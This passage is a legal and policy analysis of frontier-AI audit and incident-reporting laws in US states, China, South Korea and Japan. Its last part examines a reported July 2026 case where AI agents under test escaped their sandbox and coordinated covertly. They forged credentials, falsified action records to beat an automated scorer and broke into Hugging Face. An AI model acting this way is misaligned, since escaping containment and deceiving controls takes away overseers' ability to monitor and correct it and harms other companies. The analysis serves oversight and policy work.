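The simplest audit would confirm that the framework and the transparency report exist and cover the required subjects. A more demanding audit would compare test logs, approval records and release dates to establish whether the company kept its promise. To address whether the model is safe, the auditor would also have to ask whether the tests were good enough to detect the danger and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

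| What the auditor checks | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The required documents exist | Compulsory each year | Sets rules for the auditor if the company commissions an audit | Not its main purpose |
| The company follows them | Compulsory each year | Sets rules for the auditor if the company commissions an audit | Not its main purpose |
| The measures make the model acceptably safe | Not directly | Not directly | Prepares organisations to judge this, but no developer has to use them |

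Illinois comes closest to the third check through its ban on false statements. If a company claimed its model posed little catastrophic risk, an auditor could ask whether it had reasonable grounds for the claim. But a company could set a high threshold for danger, honestly report that its model fell below it, and pass the audit even if most experts thought the threshold reckless.

An audit can approve a manufacturer's quality system and still miss a dangerous product, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Under European rules, PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP knew about every visit in advance. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material.

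TÜV had neither inspected the implants nor examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules then in force imposed no general duty to inspect products, examine business records or make surprise visits. An auditor had to take further steps only if there was evidence that a product might break the rules. The EU's later medical device regulation requires unannounced audits and tests of product samples.

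Illinois's auditors will have better access to internal records than TÜV used. But the Act does not provide for surprise visits, so a developer that wanted to deceive its auditor could prepare the files beforehand. Testing the model itself, including the version that staff use internally, would be the equivalent of testing the silicone.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. An annual review of files chosen under the developer's security rules would rank near the lower end.

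### Will auditors be lenient?

Critics of this kind of arrangement argue that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to do so, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. SB 315 lets the developer choose a new auditor every year, so a company that dislikes one report can look for a more lenient firm.

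The small market makes this worse, because if only eight companies need an audit, an auditor that offends one of them risks losing an eighth of its potential clients. Large accounting firms would depend less on any single developer, but they may also want to sell developers other services. AB 1405 addresses that conflict more fully than the Illinois Act because it covers business relationships and bars auditors from reviewing their own work.

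Publication offers some protection because Illinois's auditors must sign their reports and describe their methods. A firm that approved a company shortly before a serious failure could therefore lose its reputation. This works only if the redacted reports still let outsiders see what the auditor missed.

A stronger remedy would be to ensure that an auditor's income doesn't depend on being chosen by the developer. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from government funding or a pooled fund. It also suggested that evaluators publish their own reviews and be largely free to criticise the developer's conduct. California's November recommendations raise the possibility of the state assigning evaluators, and in his order, Newsom also asked about placing them inside the laboratories. SB 315 includes none of these measures, so its safeguards against leniency remain rather weak.

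### Will there be enough auditors, and what will they measure against?

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance raised a similar concern about an earlier version of the bill and added that audits are costly.

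Illinois allows almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. It also lets auditors contract with experts, so a few specialists could serve several auditors. Because so few companies qualify, the state needs perhaps only a handful of teams by 2028. These teams must understand frontier models and not already depend on the developers, so they may still be hard to find. California's criteria should help, because an Illinois developer could choose an organisation that California has designated, although Illinois law does not require this.

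Immature standards are a bigger problem for the third kind of check than for the other two. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test before release without judging how good the test was. But to judge whether the model is safe, the auditor has to know how much evidence is enough, and experts have not agreed on that.

AB 1405 requires auditors to use widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" and to disclose the limits of their work. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards itself. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, and the final law omits the commission.

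Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments would learn what to require by trying third-party testing and studying the results. The Illinois audit could serve this purpose if its reports describe their methods in enough detail for other auditors to compare them. If governments wait for finished standards before requiring audits, firms will have little reason in the meantime to train specialists to carry them out.

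## Duties to cooperate in China, South Korea and Japan

China's rules for AI companies grew out of its controls on online content and network security. South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on developers above a compute threshold, as the American state laws do. Japan's AI Promotion Act requires businesses to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to report that a model has escaped its control.

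### China: illegal content and inspections

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user doing something illegal with the service, it must warn the user, or restrict or end their access, then keep the records and report. The article sets no deadline in hours or days for either report.

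The Future of Life Institute describes this as a reporting system for "information-integrity compliance", with no direct link to catastrophic risks. It notes a similar duty in China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated or altered media. If a chatbot produced banned political material, its provider would have to report it. But Article 14 would not apply if a model disabled its own monitoring during an internal test, because there would be no illegal content and no user breaking the law.

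Under Article 19, providers must cooperate when the authorities inspect their services. They must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, the rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. They must also give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. Inspectors have to protect trade secrets and personal information.

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures lets officials question a developer, but only after they start an inspection. They probably could not use it to examine a model that the developer runs only internally, because the Measures do not apply to generative AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

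Chinese authorities use existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information to penalise violations. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, publicly criticise the provider or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. Suspension could cost a company far more than a fine if its main product is a chatbot.

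### China: cybersecurity incidents

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. China grades cybersecurity incidents at four levels, and operators must report those in the top three. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report to their sector's regulator and the police. Most other companies that run networks, including AI developers, have four hours to report to the cyberspace administration in their province.

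The first report describes the incident, its effects, the operator's response and a preliminary view of the cause. If the operator does not yet know all of this, it can report the basic facts and add the rest later. The operator must submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident, covering the cause, the damage, who was responsible and what it has changed. Operators that conceal an incident can face heavier punishment if serious harm results. Those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

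These measures cover incidents that harm networks, information systems or the data in them, including harm from software faults. A model's escape could therefore be reportable, depending on the damage:

- If a model broke out of its test environment and brought down the developer's servers, the developer would probably have to report a sufficiently serious outage.
- If the model attacked another company, that company might have to report the damage to its own network. It is less clear that the developer would have to report too.
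- If the model copied its weights to an outside computer without disrupting anything, the developer would have to decide whether this had harmed its data seriously enough to count.

The grading criteria include lost service, leaked data and economic damage, but not whether a developer can still control its model. A model's escape could therefore alarm AI researchers but fall below the reporting threshold.

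The Chinese developer Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, told the Future of Life Institute that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber threats. It also said it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. These are the company's own claims, and the rules described above do not specifically require either measure.

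### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties are in Article 32 and apply only to AI that meets three conditions: it took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, uses the most advanced technology, and risks a widespread and significant effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk based on training compute alone.

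A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's lifecycle. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also applies to foreign AI that affects users or markets in South Korea (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a domestic representative, who can file the results for them.

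Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reported that legislators wrote the safety duty with loss of control in mind, and that the government believed no model in the world yet met the conditions. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥* also reported that practically no model was immediately subject to the duty. The government may have been counting all three conditions rather than compute alone, since California uses the same compute figure to identify frontier developers.

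The ministry has stronger powers to investigate than California has under SB 53. Article 40 lets it demand documents if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Officials can also enter a company's premises and examine its records, a power the EU's AI Act does not give the Commission over model providers. If it finds a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

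A company that disobeys a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (민, 곽 and 조, 2026, *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*), which is roughly $20,000, or about 2% of California's maximum of $1 million. A large developer could easily afford this, so the Act depends more on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government than on the fine.

The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) reports that during that period, officials will investigate and impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations. An escaped model that had not hurt anyone would probably not qualify.

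### A missing channel and a draft to fill it

Companies must monitor safety incidents, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the Basic Act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting them. A company might mention an incident when it files its results, but the Act does not require it to alert the ministry each time one happens.

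In August 2026, the ministry was consulting on a notice that would add this duty. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a response from a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out three deadlines. The company would report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and submit its final findings within 15 days of the same report. The findings would cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent recurrence.

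If a company became aware of an incident on 1 June and used all the time allowed, its reports to South Korea would be due on 2, 9 and 17 June, and the last would fully explain the cause. If the incident also qualified under California's SB 53, the company's first notice to California would be due on 16 June, a day before that full explanation, and would need only a short description.

BSA objects that companies cannot finish such an analysis in 15 days and should submit it "as soon as practicable". The objection is fairly persuasive for complicated failures, since the EU's Code allows 60 days after an incident is resolved. BSA's objection to the 24-hour deadline is weaker, because a first report can be brief. BSA also wants the deadline to run only from when a company confirms an incident, which would let a slow internal investigation delay the warning. New York's test of reasonable belief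 also allows for uncertainty about whether an incident has occurred, but it gives the company less control over the timing.

The draft's definition of an incident covers cases in which a malfunction or similar cause harms someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety. BSA points out that South Korea's constitution protects many rights, including privacy and freedom of occupation, so companies might have to report fairly minor errors. It warns that they might then assess fewer risks to avoid creating reportable ones.

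But the same definition could leave out a case in which a model escaped and was caught before it harmed anyone. Under the draft, South Korea would therefore get fast reports of some modest harms but not of the kind of near miss that the Act's safety duty is meant to prevent.

BSA also asks who should bear the duty when one company builds a model and another fine-tunes it. Under the draft, a company whose "substantial modification" pushes a smaller model over the threshold takes on all the Article 32 duties. It would have to assess risks from the original training even though it may never have seen the training data or test results. BSA proposes limiting the second company's duties to the risks it added. This would be fairer to that company, but nobody would have to assess the original model under Article 32 if it was below the threshold.

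### Japan: cooperation without a penalty

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and its main provisions were in force by September. Article 7 says that businesses developing, providing or using AI must cooperate with measures taken by the national and local governments. Like the EU's general duty to cooperate, the article sets no deadline and does not list what a company must hand over. Unlike EU law, the Act includes no separate powers to demand documents and impose fines.

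Under Article 16, the government studies AI developments and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information. A ministry could ask a developer about an incident, advise it to change its safeguards, and publish its findings. Public criticism might damage the company's reputation, but the Act does not let officials search its offices, order it to withdraw a model or fine it for refusing to cooperate. They would have to use another law, such as Japan's law on personal information.

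Guidance can carry more force in Japan than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", citing the national security screening of telecommunications suppliers as an example. It is uncertain how well such guidance would work with an American developer that had few Japanese government customers and little contact with the ministries.

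Public contracts give the Japanese government more definite leverage. Its 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI requires testing before release and again after a major update. Schwab and colleagues record two incident-reporting provisions in it, one for public bodies and one for their suppliers. A supplier that ignored the requirements could lose business, but they would not apply to a developer that did not sell to the government. The government could therefore hear quickly about a fault in a ministry's chatbot without learning of a more dangerous model still in a developer's laboratory.

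### How the survey of twenty jurisdictions worked

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including South Korea and Japan. They excluded China and the United States to compare places without a frontier developer of their own. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched original legal and policy texts for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incidents, and found 101 relevant instruments. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

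The researchers also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so that readers could tell whether a duty was absent or had not been researched. Their 105 records on serious incidents comprised 27 provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting and 78 confirmed absences. Counted by jurisdiction, eight had no reporting duty at all, while France and Germany had none apart from the EU's.

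Many of the 27 provisions would be difficult to enforce. Schwab and colleagues checked each one for a named recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only two provisions in EU law and one in a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts stated both a deadline and a consequence. Nineteen stated no consequence. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required AI providers to report serious AI incidents.

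These counts have some limits. The paper is a working draft and relies partly on AI-assisted translation for Korean texts. It counts only duties triggered by serious harm, so a law that required companies to report only near misses would be recorded as having no duty. It also studies what the texts say, which can understate the influence of guidance in countries such as Japan.

### Building a channel or borrowing one

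Some governments create a reporting channel for AI, while others extend an existing one for problems such as cyberattacks or financial crime. The survey found eight of these extended channels, seven of them in non-binding guidance. Their terms vary, as the examples below show.

| Reporting rule | Type of channel | Deadline | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's resolution on AI in courts | Built for AI | 72 hours | Corrective orders |
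| Japan's procurement guideline | Built for AI | No fixed period | None |
| Indian cybersecurity guidance | Borrowed from cybersecurity | 6 hours | None |
| South Korean financial guidance | Borrowed from financial supervision | Immediately | None |
| India's rules for online intermediaries | Borrowed from online safety | No fixed period | Loss of legal protection for users' content |

An existing regulator's reporting channel can start handling AI incidents quickly because the regulator already knows the companies, has staff to receive reports and may have power over the companies' licences. Financial regulators also have experience in connecting incidents, and some require firms to look for a common cause behind several failures. None of the AI reporting rules in the survey requires this. If the same weakness appeared in models from five developers, no authority in the survey would be specifically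 responsible for connecting the five reports.

South Korea's financial guidance asks firms to report an AI incident that could threaten the financial system, even if it has not happened yet. This trigger is broader than the one in the ministry's draft notice, but the guidance is voluntary and applies only to financial companies. A bank might report that its AI model had started making unauthorised trades, but the model's developer would have no duty under the guidance to report the same behaviour during its own tests.

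China's cybersecurity measures have the other limit. They can require the developer itself to report within four hours, but only if the event seriously harms a network or its data. Schwab and colleagues point out the same limit elsewhere in reporting channels not designed for AI, since an AI failure may cause no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, and so trigger no report.

A reporting channel built for AI avoids this problem only if it has the right trigger. The EU's statutory definition still depends on harm, and South Korea's draft would have a similar gap. Governments can also adapt existing reporting systems. India's cybersecurity guidance lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that must be reported within six hours, and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions involving deepfakes or generative AI.

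China could similarly add a model's escape, or the theft of its weights, to the incidents that developers must report to its cybersecurity authorities. This would probably be faster than building a new agency, and developers already have to use the existing reporting system. The authorities would still need staff who understand AI well enough to judge whether a model is back under control, and the rule would need to cover internal models as clearly as public ones.

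## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach as a test of reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model set up to act on a computer by itself, for example by running programs or sending internet requests. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did.

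The breach was serious but injured nobody, so it is a hard case for laws that define incidents by the harm they cause. California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover it. The EU's definition fits it better, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applied to the models.

### From the first warnings to the August reports

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, a closed environment, to keep the agents off the internet.

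Two models took part. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, in the middle of the events. OpenAI's August technical report attributes most of the attack to the internal model and gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
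| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
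| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

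For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A duty to report within days of discovery would not have made OpenAI find out sooner.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

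About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through the internal software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR found that their main aim in breaking into Hugging Face seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, although early accounts assumed that it was to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

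OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and a copy of the messages. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. But the team could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect data from OpenAI's systems directly. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out:

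- the escapes in May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and how training had produced it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

A regulator would probably want answers to these questions before letting the tests resume. METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

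OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

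Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The researchers found mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### Which American laws applied

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition of an incident, so the result would probably have been similar under them.

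Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below catastrophic scale, which rules out the three kinds of reportable event that require actual harm. The remaining kind is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide this category into three elements and conclude that the breach arguably did not have to be reported. They wrote in July, before the investigators published their evidence.

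### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They may instead have been using every available means to complete their tasks. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

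The August reports make deception easier to establish. Agents presented forged credentials to OpenAI's internal software store to gain administrator rights. Some also falsified the record of their actions, so a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. The falsifications it found were small tests, although it could have missed subtler ones.

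OpenAI could reply that none of this was directed at its staff. METR found that when the agents falsified records, their reasoning was always about the automated scorer, and the check they were trying to beat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI could also argue that a scorer measures performance, whereas the law refers to the developer's "controls or monitoring".

This reply is weaker when applied to the forged credentials, because access rights are clearly a control. The definition also does not require the model to deceive a person. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. If a developer relies on software to watch its models, tricking that software should count as subverting the developer's monitoring.

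Deceiving Hugging Face would not count by itself. One agent did this when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to the company's code under a harmless description.

### Was this an evaluation designed to elicit deception?

The definition excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, and a broad reading of "this behavior" might include everything an agent does while trying to hack.

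The narrower reading seems better. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. OpenAI was testing whether a model could break into a test program, not whether it would forge credentials on OpenAI's own network. The impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but ExploitGym's developers had not intended them to be impossible. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably meets this element.

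### Did it show a higher risk of catastrophe?

The remaining element is the most difficult. The deception must occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets this standard. An AI system becomes more dangerous when it gets better at cyberattacks, but the same is true of most improvements in capability. The breach caused little financial damage and no injuries, so they consider it too remote from the disasters the law describes.

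The other side has a reasonable case. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes disasters that arise when a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both on a smaller scale. Hundreds of them cooperated, they regained internet access within days of a repair, and OpenAI did not recognise the attack as it happened. If the same failure had led agents into a hospital's network, people could have died. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot".

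The word "demonstrates" also creates a timing problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day reporting period ended on 4 August. The outside investigators finished their last visit on 16 August, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report before it had their full findings. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers establish facts before they report, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts.

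A developer could therefore decide in good faith that the breach was not reportable. The public might not learn what OpenAI decided, because California keeps incident reports confidential. The state would also have learned little from a report, because California's form is so short.

State attorneys general used their general investigative powers instead. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena.

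### Applying the EU's definition

The attack would count under the EU's definition if it led to one of the Act's four harms, or if it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's guidelines. The definition does not require that a model deceived anyone or that a catastrophe has become more likely.

Of the four harms, serious harm to property seems the closest fit. Hugging Face lost control of parts of its systems and had to replace stolen credentials. But the published accounts mainly describe intrusion and copying rather than destruction, and copying code does not deprive its owner of it. The Commission could argue that the cost of investigating and rebuilding systems counts as harm to property. It would also have to show that the harm was serious, and the Act does not define "serious".

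If the copied data included personal information, the breach could also have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but the accounts do not establish that it did.

A serious cybersecurity breach is a more promising basis for reporting. The guidelines leave open whether a model's attack on somebody else counts, but the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. The Next Web reports that they read 956 stored secrets there and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. This would be hard to describe as unrelated to the model's infrastructure, although published accounts do not report that anyone took model weights.

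Causation is easier to establish because the agents carried out the intrusion themselves. They also exploited passwords that other people had exposed and flaws in other companies' software, but an incident can count even if the model causes the harm only indirectly.

If the breach qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day limit, counted from 20 July, gave OpenAI until 25 July to report.

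The events of 5 July matter more for prevention. That day, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software store. If this was already a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report would have given the AI Office a reason to ask why OpenAI had restarted the tests, though the office might not have read it in time or known what to do.

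### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

These deadlines matter only if the Act applied to the models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exemption covers OpenAI's tests.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the activity was exempt because OpenAI was testing an unreleased internal model on its own premises. He adds that the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of models on the market, and concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the same gap would appear whenever such a test went wrong.

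A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a different answer. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to the official, this happened at Hugging Face.

The Commission's position makes sense as policy, since the exemption protects research and an attack on another company's servers is no longer just research. The text also gives it some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in the real world (MLex, 2026). The Commission can argue that a test becomes real-world testing when agents act on real companies' systems.

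But the exemption depends on whether a company has put a model on the market. An escape changes where the model acts but doesn't make it available to customers. "Real-world testing" also suggests a planned trial, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents offline. A court could decide that legislators never considered an accidental escape and would have to amend the Act to cover it.

### The released model

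The lawyers' argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before 9 July, OpenAI could say it was testing an unreleased model. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July, when Sol was already on the market. Assuming the release included the EU, the exemption for work before a model reaches the market no longer covered Sol.

Sol had a smaller part in the attack, but it did more than exchange messages. One agent running on Sol repeated an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server. A second agent running on Sol copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI might therefore have had a duty to report what Sol did even if the internal model was exempt. Any useful report would also have had to explain the internal model's role.

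The agents used a version of Sol without the safeguards that protect the commercial product, so OpenAI could argue that it had not released that version. However, the Commission treats successive versions as one model, and turning off a safeguard does not obviously create a new model. If it did, a company could avoid its duties by testing a released model in a more dangerous form.

The argument from Sol does not apply to the warning of 5 July, because neither model was on the market then. It is therefore least certain whether the AI Act applied at that point, which is when a report could have done the most good.

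### How far the Act reaches internal models

The dispute over the internal model depends partly on what OpenAI used it for. According to Recital 97 of the Act, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research.

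An internal model can still contribute to a product, for example by generating training data for another model. METR did not investigate whether this model would have done so, and OpenAI redacted some details of its training and use. The AI Office would need that information to judge whether the model was purely internal.

Another internal model was involved in the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI describes it as a distinct model from the same family as Astra, its next model, but with different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI has not said whether the two models came from the same main training run. If they did, the Commission might treat them as one model, and preparing Astra for the market could then bring the earlier internal model within the Act.

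Küsters contrasts this uncertainty with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. He suggests that the Commission clarify, through the Code or its guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents that occur before release. Cooperative companies would then know what to do. But guidance cannot extend the Act to activity that Article 2(8) excludes, so a company that refused to report could still challenge the guidance in court.

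### Why OpenAI's briefing does not settle the matter

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them of the breach before it became public, and that Anthropic had done the same for a separate set of hacks, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information and said they would consider whether to follow up "more formally".

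This does not show that OpenAI had a legal duty to report. A company that has signed the Code and expects to deal with the AI Office for years has good reasons to share bad news, even if it believes the Act does not apply. The officials described bilateral contact and did not say that OpenAI had filed a report under Article 55. OpenAI later filed a formal report about a German wiki, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that even for that report, nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting.

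If reporting an incident meant accepting that the law covered them, companies would have a reason to stay silent in doubtful cases. It would be sensible for the Commission not to treat a report as an admission that the law covers the company, just as a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The legal basis determines what OpenAI must still provide. The Code requires a root-cause analysis and further reports only for a reportable incident. In a voluntary briefing, the company chooses what to include. The Commission can later demand more, as it did with its first formal requests, but it has to know what to ask for.

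The duty to report already applied in July, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, the Commission might have treated continued silence after 2 August as an infringement. OpenAI's early briefing makes such a case less likely, so the question of scope may stay unresolved until a company refuses to cooperate.

### Reporting what staff can observe

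Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft and loss of control over a model reportable even if no harm follows. They would also require reports of events that show unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as cyberattack, or failures of a company's security. LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 turn much of this into a list of specific events, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own.

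An observable event is one that staff can confirm from logs or other records without deciding what the model intended. OpenAI's staff confirmed several such events before they learned of the attack on Hugging Face.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Clearly reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under a rule based on observable events? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents had reached the internet without permission | No | Yes, if the rule covers escapes from a test environment |
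| 27 June: agents were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network | No | Yes, if the rule covers unauthorised activity inside the company |
| 5 July: agents had administrator control of that service | No | Yes, if the rule covers getting around a developer's controls |
| 20 July: agents had broken into another company | No, the definition is open to dispute | Yes |

The events before 20 July were near misses for the public. Nobody outside OpenAI was known to have been harmed, but the agents had shown that the barriers between them and the internet could fail. A state agency that received reports of these events could have asked whether the repairs made in early July addressed the cause. Those repairs fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents found another way out within a day of the tests resuming.

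OpenAI's plans show that companies can define such events. It is writing internal rules that require staff to escalate cases in which a model tries to get around boundaries, agents coordinate without authorisation, or another company's security is circumvented. These rules trigger an internal response rather than a report to an authority, but legislators could use similar terms.

Events that staff can observe are also easier to report quickly. Both companies could confirm by 20 July that the intrusion had occurred, but early descriptions of the attack were wrong or uncertain about its motive. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later revised what it had said publicly, including which outside accounts the agents had used. A short first notice, followed by dated corrections, could allow for such changes.

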